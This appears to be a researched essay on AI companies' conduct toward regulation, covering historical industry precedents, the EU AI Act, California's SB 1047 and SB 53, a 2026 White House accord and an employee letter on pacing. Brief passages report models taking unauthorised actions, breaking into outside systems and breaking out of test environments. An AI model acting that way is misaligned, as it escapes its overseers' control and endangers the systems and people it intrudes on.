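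DuPont changed its position on CFCs after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year its own scientists calculated that growing production would cause serious ozone losses, and in September 1986 the company called for international limits that would hold production at roughly the existing level. In 1987 it was still telling Congress that there was "no immediate crisis", according to *Du Pont*, a campaign group's paper. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, required cuts of 50% by the end of the century. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

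Maxwell and Briscoe argue that money explains much of this. Too many factories were making CFCs, prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, and the two main types earned little profit. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. They would be harder to make, so fewer companies would compete, and DuPont had the research staff to be among the first to make them. But customers would not switch to a more expensive chemical while CFCs were available, so only governments could create the market. They had to do it internationally, or European producers would take DuPont's customers again.

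The historian Edward Parson rejects a further claim, made in some accounts, that DuPont already had a substitute waiting (Grist, 2011). Dialogue Earth notes that in 1980 DuPont patented a way to make HFC-134a, which became the leading replacement. But Parson writes that although any competent chemist could have listed the likely candidates in 1974, DuPont said in 1979 that turning one into a product would take ten years of research, and repeated this in 1986 because it had done no work in between. The important breakthroughs came from 1988 onwards, and the threat of regulation prompted the research.

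Parson also disputes that DuPont wanted the rules it got. The company had cautiously accepted a freeze and was furious when American negotiators pushed for deep cuts. Industry executives felt punished for a good deed. Parson traces the story of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 journal article that relied on executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor. He probably means an article Maxwell co-wrote, since it appeared in the same journal that year and dealt with the British response.

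The two sides are closer than this suggests. Maxwell and Briscoe's 1997 argument no longer depended on a secret breakthrough. They credited DuPont only with limited progress and a strong research department, but a company can expect to develop substitutes before its competitors even if it doesn't have one yet. DuPont's spending fits Parson's dates. It spent more than $30 million on alternatives in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, after governments had signed the treaty. But if profit had been the main motive from the start, DuPont would have had little reason to fight the 50% cuts, which would have created the new market sooner. Commercial interest explains its enthusiasm after 1988 better than its change of mind in 1986, when stricter American rules also looked likely.

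DuPont's profits were not as large as it had hoped either. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes, and electronics companies found that they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions instead. The public did better, because the danger was real and the protocol has ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

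### How the six cases compare

Only two of the six asked for their own activity to be slowed or ended, and neither request closely matches what Amodei asked of legislators in 2026. The biologists made their request to one another, and resisted when Congress tried to make caution compulsory. DuPont asked governments to limit an ageing product with thin profits, and it hoped to sell the replacement. Frontier models are the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither company has a safer, more expensive product to replace them.

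The motives of those who asked for rules were also a poor guide to the size of the danger. The biologists had perhaps the least to gain from their pause, and the hazard they feared hardly existed. Philip Morris was bargaining to protect itself, and everyone knew its product was deadly.

An industry asked to be slowed in two of these six cases, but this doesn't show how often industries do so. The cases are useful together because they differ so much, and another six could easily include no such request, or several. They also leave out the many companies that opposed every rule, and those that asked for rules quietly and that historians haven't studied.

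| Case | What the asker wanted | What it stood to gain | What followed | Was the danger real? | Slow or end its own activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large meatpackers, 1906 | Inspection at public expense | Exports, and burdens on small competitors | Meat Inspection Act, 1906 | Yes | No |
| AT&T, from 1907 | A regulated monopoly | Freedom from competition | Regulation, and a monopoly until 1984 | Partly | No |
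| Philip Morris, from 2000 | FDA oversight without a ban | A secure lead, reputation, legal protection | Tobacco Control Act, 2009 | Yes | No |
| Bankman-Fried, 2022 | CFTC oversight of crypto | Respectability and a familiar regulator | The bill lapsed | Yes, at FTX itself | No |
| Biologists, from 1974 | A pause, then safety guidelines | Public trust and control of their own rules | NIH guidelines, 1976, but no federal law | Hardly | Yes, for some experiments |
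| DuPont, from 1986 | A cap on CFCs, then an end to them | A market for dearer substitutes | Montreal Protocol, 1987, then a full phase-out | Yes | Yes |

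## Do AI companies act as they speak?

The clearest evidence about Philip Morris came from its lobbyists' reaction to a draft bill that lacked a clause they wanted. AI companies have also had to respond to draft rules since 2022, and their records differ a good deal. Anthropic has supported several rules that would bind it, and now follows parts of its own proposals though no law requires it to. OpenAI asked the Senate for licensing in 2023 but resisted most of the binding rules that legislators drafted before and after. Meta has asked for few AI rules and fought many, so its conduct matches its words better than OpenAI's does.

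A company that has asked for regulation can oppose a particular bill without being hypocritical. It may think the bill is badly written, prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, or have changed its mind because of new evidence. It is fair to call a company hypocritical when it resists the kind of rule it has publicly asked for and none of these reasons explains why.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

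The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal put heavy duties on suppliers of AI for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing. They would have to manage risks, keep detailed records and arrange for human oversight. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, did not fit this scheme, and in 2022 European legislators considered treating them as high-risk by default.

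In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper opposing a proposal to treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It also opposed an amendment covering systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work, and said that requiring labels on such material would be enough. TIME obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and reported on it in June 2023. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved that month gave general-purpose models a lighter set of duties, including risk assessments. Other companies had lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's paper influenced the result.

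On 24 May 2023, eight days after he asked the Senate for licensing, Altman told an audience in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. He worried that the law might classify ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

Altman's two positions are compatible. The licence he described to senators was for models above a capability threshold, and GPT-3 presumably fell below it. A company can sincerely want light rules for today's models and strict ones for more powerful models later. This position is also convenient, because the strict rules never apply to anything the company is already selling. The episode looks more like opposition to a particular bill than hypocrisy, but it shows that OpenAI was most enthusiastic about regulation where no draft law existed.

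Others besides OpenAI wanted a lighter EU AI Act. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct, and the French startup Mistral lobbied for the change. The final act kept binding duties, including requirements that developers of the largest models test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, while Meta refused.

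### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, was the first serious American attempt to bind frontier developers. Its final version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to meet these requirements.

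According to CEPA's *A high voltage vision to regulate AI*, the original bill would have created a new state division to set and enforce standards for AI developers. Industry opposed the bill, and in August 2024 legislators removed the division and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

Anthropic had asked for some of those changes. In July it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, asking them to drop the new agency and to punish companies for actual catastrophes rather than for inadequate precautions. After they made most of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI the bill would have covered, said California should probably pass it. Google, Meta and the venture capital firm a16z opposed it.

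OpenAI also opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that rules on frontier models should come from the federal government, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions, and that leaving the state would not exempt companies that still did business there. The bill also required less than Altman had asked for, since developers would not have needed permission to build or release a model.

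A preference for national rules explains part of OpenAI's opposition to the state bill. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had endorsed three bills in the US Senate, one of which would have made the government's AI Safety Institute permanent. But the institute's standards would have been voluntary. OpenAI was opposing a binding state rule when no binding federal rule was close to passing, and the federal bills it supported would have required little of it. This episode is harder to reconcile with what Altman had told the Senate than any other before 2025.

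Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Anthropic's requests have also changed. In 2024 it asked California to drop a proposed agency, and in June 2026 it asked Congress for one that could block releases. Amodei attributes the change to new evidence, above all the threat to computer security that Claude Mythos Preview revealed. That is a believable reason to want a stronger law, but it doesn't show that the California agency was a bad idea in 2024. An agency created then would have had time to hire staff before Mythos arrived.

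### The campaign to override state laws

In its March 2025 suggestions for a national AI plan, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to give relief from state AI laws to companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Google also asked for federal preemption. At a Senate hearing on 8 May, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas asked Altman how harmful it would be to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous", although the licensing he had recommended to the Senate two years earlier was also a system of prior approval.

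The question was leading, and Altman could have meant that he disliked only heavy-handed regulation. But he had learned nothing in those two years that made AI look less dangerous. The political situation had changed much more. President Trump had revoked the previous administration's AI order on his first day in office, and the committee's Republican leaders wanted to hear that regulation would help China.

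Two weeks later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to the Financial Times, lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep the ban. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, calling a ten-year moratorium far too blunt when AI was changing so fast. He instead proposed a federal disclosure standard that could override state laws once it existed.

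The House bill contained no national rule to replace the state ones, so for ten years most states would have had no enforceable AI rules. A company that supported the bill could not claim that it only wanted one national rule instead of fifty state rules.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ban. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass it, through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order didn't need a vote in Congress, but the state laws stay in force unless a judge strikes them down.

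### California's SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less than SB 1047. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The bill had no shutdown requirement and no new liability for disasters, and legislators dropped a plan for independent audits before the final vote.

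Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 on 8 September 2025, the first major developer to do so. It said it would prefer a federal standard but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for Washington to agree on one. The bill would have required little change from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, because all three already published the kind of safety framework it required, but OpenAI and Google did not endorse it.

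In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom, without naming SB 53, to ask that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code or agreed to testing with the federal government. Its concern about duplicated paperwork was reasonable, but the federal testing agreements were voluntary, so a company could have met a state legal duty through an arrangement it was free to leave. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing the earlier bill. OpenAI then said it was pleased that the law left a path to harmonising state and federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step.

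OpenAI's position looked worse the following month, when Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small advocacy group Encode, said the company had subpoenaed his private messages about SB 53, which Encode had campaigned for. OpenAI issued the subpoena in its lawsuit with Musk. Kwon explained that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for it. That could justify questions about Encode's funding, but it is harder to see why the case required messages about a state safety law.

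The table sets out the positions of four companies on the three American proposals.

| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | Overriding state laws, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed the ten-year ban | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for relief from state laws | Did not endorse; asked for another way to comply |
| Google | Opposed | Asked for preemption | Did not endorse |
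| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied for the ban | Did not endorse; welcomed it once signed |

### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI and Anthropic both spend far more on federal lobbying than they did in 2023, when Altman first testified. OpenAI reported spending about $260,000 in 2023, $1.8 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025. Anthropic reported about $280,000, $720,000 and $3.1 million for the same years. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, though it lobbied on much besides AI. As with Facebook's spending a decade earlier, these totals don't show whether a company supported or opposed a bill. OpenAI and Anthropic spent similar amounts in 2025, but they wanted different policies for most of that year.

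Election spending is easier to interpret because the groups behind it state their aims. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports candidates of both parties who favour a single national framework and opposes those who favour strict state laws. Its first backers included a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, founded by two former members of Congress, one from each party. Meta has its own funds for state elections.

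| Fund | Main backers | Money | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | a16z, Brockman and other investors | $125 million raised by the end of 2025 | A national framework in place of state laws |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic, February 2026 | Disclosure rules, export controls, no preemption without strong federal rules |
| Meta's state funds | Meta | $65 million committed by February 2026 | State legislators friendly to the AI industry |

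The first target of Leading the Future was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to SB 53. Some advertisements against him were about his former job at the data company Palantir and its work for immigration enforcement, not about AI, although one of the fund's donors, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir. The RAISE Act mostly required disclosure and incident reporting, which OpenAI said it already practised, though a fund that wanted a good national law could reasonably have opposed a badly written state one. Defeating Bores would also have warned other legislators against writing such laws.

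Brockman gave the money as a private citizen, so the donation isn't strictly OpenAI's conduct, but he is the company's president. In November 2026, he and Altman wrote that AI developers must prove their safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. That view seems inconsistent with his helping in 2025 to fund a campaign against a legislator who wanted those safeguards published, though he may have changed his mind since. Anthropic's donation is easier to reconcile with its public statements, but the company also gains influence if the candidates it helps are elected.

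### Executives who wanted the rules back

By the summer of 2026 some opponents of regulation had changed sides. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) summarised Politico's interviews with executives at frontier AI companies. The industry had donated heavily to Trump's campaign, expecting him to leave AI alone. Now the executives said that his administration's improvised oversight was doing more damage than anything President Biden had proposed, and they wanted a formal framework.

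By then, the government had put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. It had also partly restored the safety review system Trump abolished. On 2 June, he signed an order that lets companies submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares this to the mandatory system he had revoked 17 months earlier.

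These executives had changed their minds because of new evidence about the government. A company can plan around a written rule, even a strict one, and challenge an official who breaks it. It can do neither when officials decide each case as it comes. The request for a framework therefore shows that the companies wanted predictability, but it is little evidence of whether they had come to think their models more dangerous. Amodei's own requests that month were based instead on what Mythos could do. He noted with some satisfaction that competitors were starting to agree with positions Anthropic had held for years.

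### What Anthropic has done without a law

Amodei's November essay describes several steps Anthropic has taken on its own. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators, as he promised in September. It has also pushed back its release schedule for frontier models, VandeHei and Allen report, and delayed the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text using a great deal of computing power.

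Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the time is mainly for improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest competitor by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead.

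Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects on alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). They had worked on pretraining, on reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards a model for good results) and on running models efficiently. The reassignment makes it less likely that the company simply used the six weeks to prepare a bigger training run. The delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells.

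Amodei says no incident prompted the November decision. Over the summer, by contrast, Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI. Stopping to find out what went wrong is ordinary caution, and a company might do it for its customers' sake alone. The November decision went further because nothing had forced it.

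How much further depends on the comparison. Each of these measures is milder than what Amodei wants the law to require.

| Measure | What Amodei wants in law | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors | Embedded evaluators at every frontier company | Has begun working with them |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | 14 days |
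| Limits on training | Government power to block it | One delay of at least six weeks |

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports the 14-day wait, which is less than a quarter of the 60 days Amodei proposes as the minimum for every company. Competition explains this difference better than hypocrisy does, because a company in a race may wait for part of that period voluntarily and ask for a law that makes every company wait for all of it. A critic could still call it hypocrisy, since nothing prevents Anthropic from waiting 60 days.

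Anthropic has been less consistent about its own promises. In 2023 it promised not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safety measures for them. TIME reported that the company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to promise to stop alone while competitors raced ahead. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a model for roughly the reason stated in the old policy. The delay counts in the company's favour, but it was Anthropic's own choice, which it can reverse, and outsiders learned about it from the chief executive's essay.

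### The White House accord

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

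- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training and after release, and that stop it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same assessment
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of the others.

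The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Banks arrange their risk controls in much the same way, but government supervisors oversee those controls, whereas the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust them to, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

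No agency enforces the accord, though a company that advertised controls it did not have might still face a claim for deceiving its customers or investors. The accord also does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei later wrote that it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That overstates the similarity, because an auditor who visits once a year to confirm that controls exist could satisfy the third layer without the ongoing access he had asked for. On the day of the accord, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

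Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, argues against relying on such promises. In Brookings' *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, he writes that the accord lets AI companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Under the four layers, for example, an auditor can find that a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what those controls are meant to do.

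Wheeler's argument applies even if the companies are honest. A few weeks before the accord, he had written in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* about the need to make sure that AI developers' decisions serve the public interest. An executive can be sincere about safety and still have to weigh it against investors' money, and self-regulation leaves that decision to the executive. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, Wheeler had raised a similar objection, "Power does not regulate itself," to the administration's recommendations to Congress.

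At a meeting of the G7 countries in the summer of 2026, AI executives proposed to share some oversight with governments through common standards. Wheeler's *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026) recommended that governments accept the offer if officials and civil society help write the standards and someone can enforce them. Hassabis and Google have suggested something similar, but without the enforcement. Google, Amazon and Meta all give money to Brookings, so Wheeler was not trying to please its donors by calling for enforcement.

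The accord's defenders could reply that a voluntary agreement takes effect at once, while a law takes years, and that six companies had never before jointly accepted outside audits. CEPA had predicted that Republican opposition and industry lobbying would block anything like SB 1047 at the federal level, and that self-regulation could be more acceptable. The accord is fairly consistent with the earlier positions of the companies that opposed binding rules. Anthropic's signature is consistent with its own position only if the company keeps asking for a law, as it did in November.

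### Products, share sales and Congress

None of this stopped the companies' ordinary business. On the day Brockman signed the accord, OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a personal assistant. While Altman was speaking at the launch, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If that is right, it is a more serious inconsistency than anything in OpenAI's lobbying, because the company could have heeded its own staff without the agreement of competitors or legislators.

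Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its prospectus, it described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors, so the warning is partly a legal precaution, though few companies would need to disclose a risk of this kind. OpenAI had postponed its own share offering on safety grounds but was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. By postponing, OpenAI avoided the scrutiny of public shareholders without running short of money.

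An AI company can consistently keep building and selling AI while asking for a law that would slow everyone, because the race is hard for any one company to leave. Continuing is harder to reconcile with believing that the next model might be catastrophic, though Amodei thinks careful companies can avoid a catastrophe.

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected,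 and one objection was enough to block the request. He said the bill gave the board too much authority and that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

Cruz was negotiating a bill about catastrophic risk with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The companies disagreed about these talks too. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that OpenAI supported them most, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the talks would let the industry regulate itself. Both companies were asking for federal regulation that month, and each could truthfully say that it supported a bill in Congress or would support a better one.

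House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. Members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement since Amodei's first essay on pacing. Frontier developers therefore still answer mainly to the EU's AI Act and to state laws such as SB 53, which lets a company weaken its safety framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

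## How do insiders' statements give employees and lawmakers cover?

The AI companies' calls for regulation had not produced a federal law by December 2026, but they had made it easier for others to ask for one. One person's statement gives cover when it protects others who say or do something similar from blame or retaliation. An engineer risks less by criticising the pace of development after the chief scientist has done so, and a senator who proposes a rule can point out that the people building the technology want one. Both effects followed a letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026.

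### The July letter

The signed statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks only that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It says that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone.

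The signatories wanted the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to use them yet. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary when he signed, but he thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 about a day later. The signers included Amodei; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety. Almost nobody from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, seems to have signed.

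OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, though OpenAI did so cautiously, placing the need for pacing "at some point in the future". On the same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the New York Times that his competitors' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", a view at odds with the spirit of the letter, which Meta's chief scientist had signed.

Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by that evening. Mowshowitz reproduces the estimates in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

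| Company | Signatures | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The staff numbers are the weak part because they come from LinkedIn, which counts people who list a company as their employer. That misses staff without a profile and includes some who have left. It also includes recruiters, lawyers and salespeople, whom the organisers may not have asked to sign. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so 10,219 must be roughly the number at DeepMind, although some of the 199 signatories may work elsewhere in Google. Trask counted signatures by searching the letter's website for each company's name, which could have counted some people twice if they also left a comment.

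These errors probably don't explain why Anthropic's share was five times Google's, but they could make every share in the table too high or too low. For example, if half of Anthropic's listed staff do technical work and nearly all of its signatories came from that half, about 20% of its technical staff signed.

### From private doubt to a public signature

Employees who think their company is moving too fast may not know how many colleagues agree with them. If they speak up alone, they could lose a promotion or, in a small industry, their next job. Their colleagues keep quiet for the same reasons, so everyone seems more content than they are. When a signed letter appears, doubtful employees learn that others share their doubts, and that everyone else at the company, including the managers, now knows this too.

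When insiders state an opinion publicly, it becomes common knowledge that they hold it, meaning that everyone knows, knows that the others know, and so on. Employees could learn from an anonymous survey how many colleagues agreed with them, but the survey would not protect anyone who then spoke up. A manager who punishes a junior employee for signing a public letter has to explain why the chief scientist, who has publicly stated the same opinion, is allowed to hold it.

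John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He was thinking more of companies than of nervous employees, and hoped the companies would start designing such mechanisms before the government became involved. The same logic applies to companies as to employees. A company is more willing to prepare for a joint slowdown if it knows that its competitors' senior scientists want one, and that its competitors know its own senior scientists do too.

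The economist Timur Kuran studied the effects of preference falsification, his term for hiding one's opinions under social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. People who disliked their governments had praised them in public, so nobody knew how little support those governments had until crowds began to gather.

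Kuran's idea fits AI companies only loosely, because their employees had discussed the dangers of AI openly for years. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But employees had taken longer to say in public that their own industry might have to slow down.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how a few people can decide whether a crowd acts. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose 100 employees are deciding whether to sign a letter, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. The employee with threshold 0 signs first. That signature is enough for the employee with threshold 1, two signatures are enough for the next, and eventually all 100 sign.

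If the second employee's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first employee still signs, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the letter ends with one signature. In general, if *F*(*n*) is the number of people whose threshold is *n* or less, then *n* signatures lead to *F*(*n*) signatures in the next round, and the process stops when *F*(*n*) = *n*. That happens at 100 signatures in the first group and at 1 in the second. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, so an outsider who saw only the signatures would badly misjudge how similar the two groups are.

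In this model, a senior person's signature can count as more than one. Granovetter considered a version in which people give extra weight to their friends, and the same arithmetic applies to bosses. If the first person to sign in the second group is a chief scientist whose signature counts as two, the two employees with a threshold of 2 will sign. That brings the weighted total to four, and everyone else then signs.

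The July figures support this account only in part. If employees had mainly been waiting to see names, publication should have brought many new signatures, but the total rose by only 90, or 8%, in about a day. Bloomberg had reported that the letter was circulating before publication, so much of the effect may have happened earlier, in private. Organisers who collect names and then publish them together spare employees from having to be the first to sign publicly. Many of the 96% who did not sign may also have disagreed with the letter or never seen it.

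Anthropic had the highest share, as the model would predict for a company whose chief executive signed. But Anthropic tends to attract people who worry about AI, and they might have signed even if the chief executive had not. Meta would be a better test, because its employees signed against Zuckerberg's known views. Mowshowitz reports a substantial number of signatures from Meta, though Trask's counts leave no more than about 130 for Meta and all the smaller companies combined.

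### What the careful wording cost

Mowshowitz called the letter masterfully worded and thought it went as far as it could without losing important signatures. It asked for preparation instead of immediate action. It used the word "pacing", where earlier campaigners had demanded a pause or a shutdown, and did not describe the worst outcomes in detail. People who disagreed about how dangerous AI is, or about when to slow it, could therefore sign it.

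Nate Soares thought the signatories had conceded too much. He leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. He objected to the opening sentence, in which they wrote that AI could help create a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

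Soares criticized the phrase "address emerging risks" because he thought an ordinary reader would take it to mean the present trouble with models that break out of their test environments, while many signatories would have meant future systems that could replace humanity. He also thought the references to security measures and oversight made the problem look manageable with normal techniques, which he expects to be useless once recursive self-improvement is well under way. He praised the sentence about capabilities outrunning control.

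Mowshowitz conceded that the opening sentence was the weakest and wished it had been stronger. He thought Soares was too harsh elsewhere. He said the phrase about emerging risks was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thought that was the right decision.

Granovetter's model illustrates Mowshowitz's worry. Suppose blunter wording would raise everyone's threshold by 1. In the group with thresholds from 0 to 99, the lowest is now 1, so nobody signs. But an organiser can restart the chain by signing first. Blunter wording is most dangerous when it would drive away the few people whose names persuade others to sign, and a letter with this many senior signatories probably depended on such people.

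Soares is right about the drawback, though. The letter made it common knowledge that more than a thousand insiders wanted the option of slowing down, but not how many wanted to use it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment beside his signature that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed but opposed any stop. A lawmaker who quoted the letter in support of an immediate slowdown would be speaking for Gao but not for viemccoy, and no one can tell from the signature count which view is more common among the signers.

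### Insiders who had less cover

Earlier insiders mostly spoke without their employer's support, and some suffered for it or expected to. Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and to the Wall Street Journal, and testified before a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. The documents included Facebook's own research on how Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies.

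Facebook answered that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had no staff reporting to her and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. A company can make this kind of criticism of one former employee much more easily than of its chief scientist. But Haugen had documents, which the signatories of the July letter did not offer, so senators could quote Facebook's research against it whatever the company said about her.

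In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee who signed by name was Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who also signed the July letter two years later.

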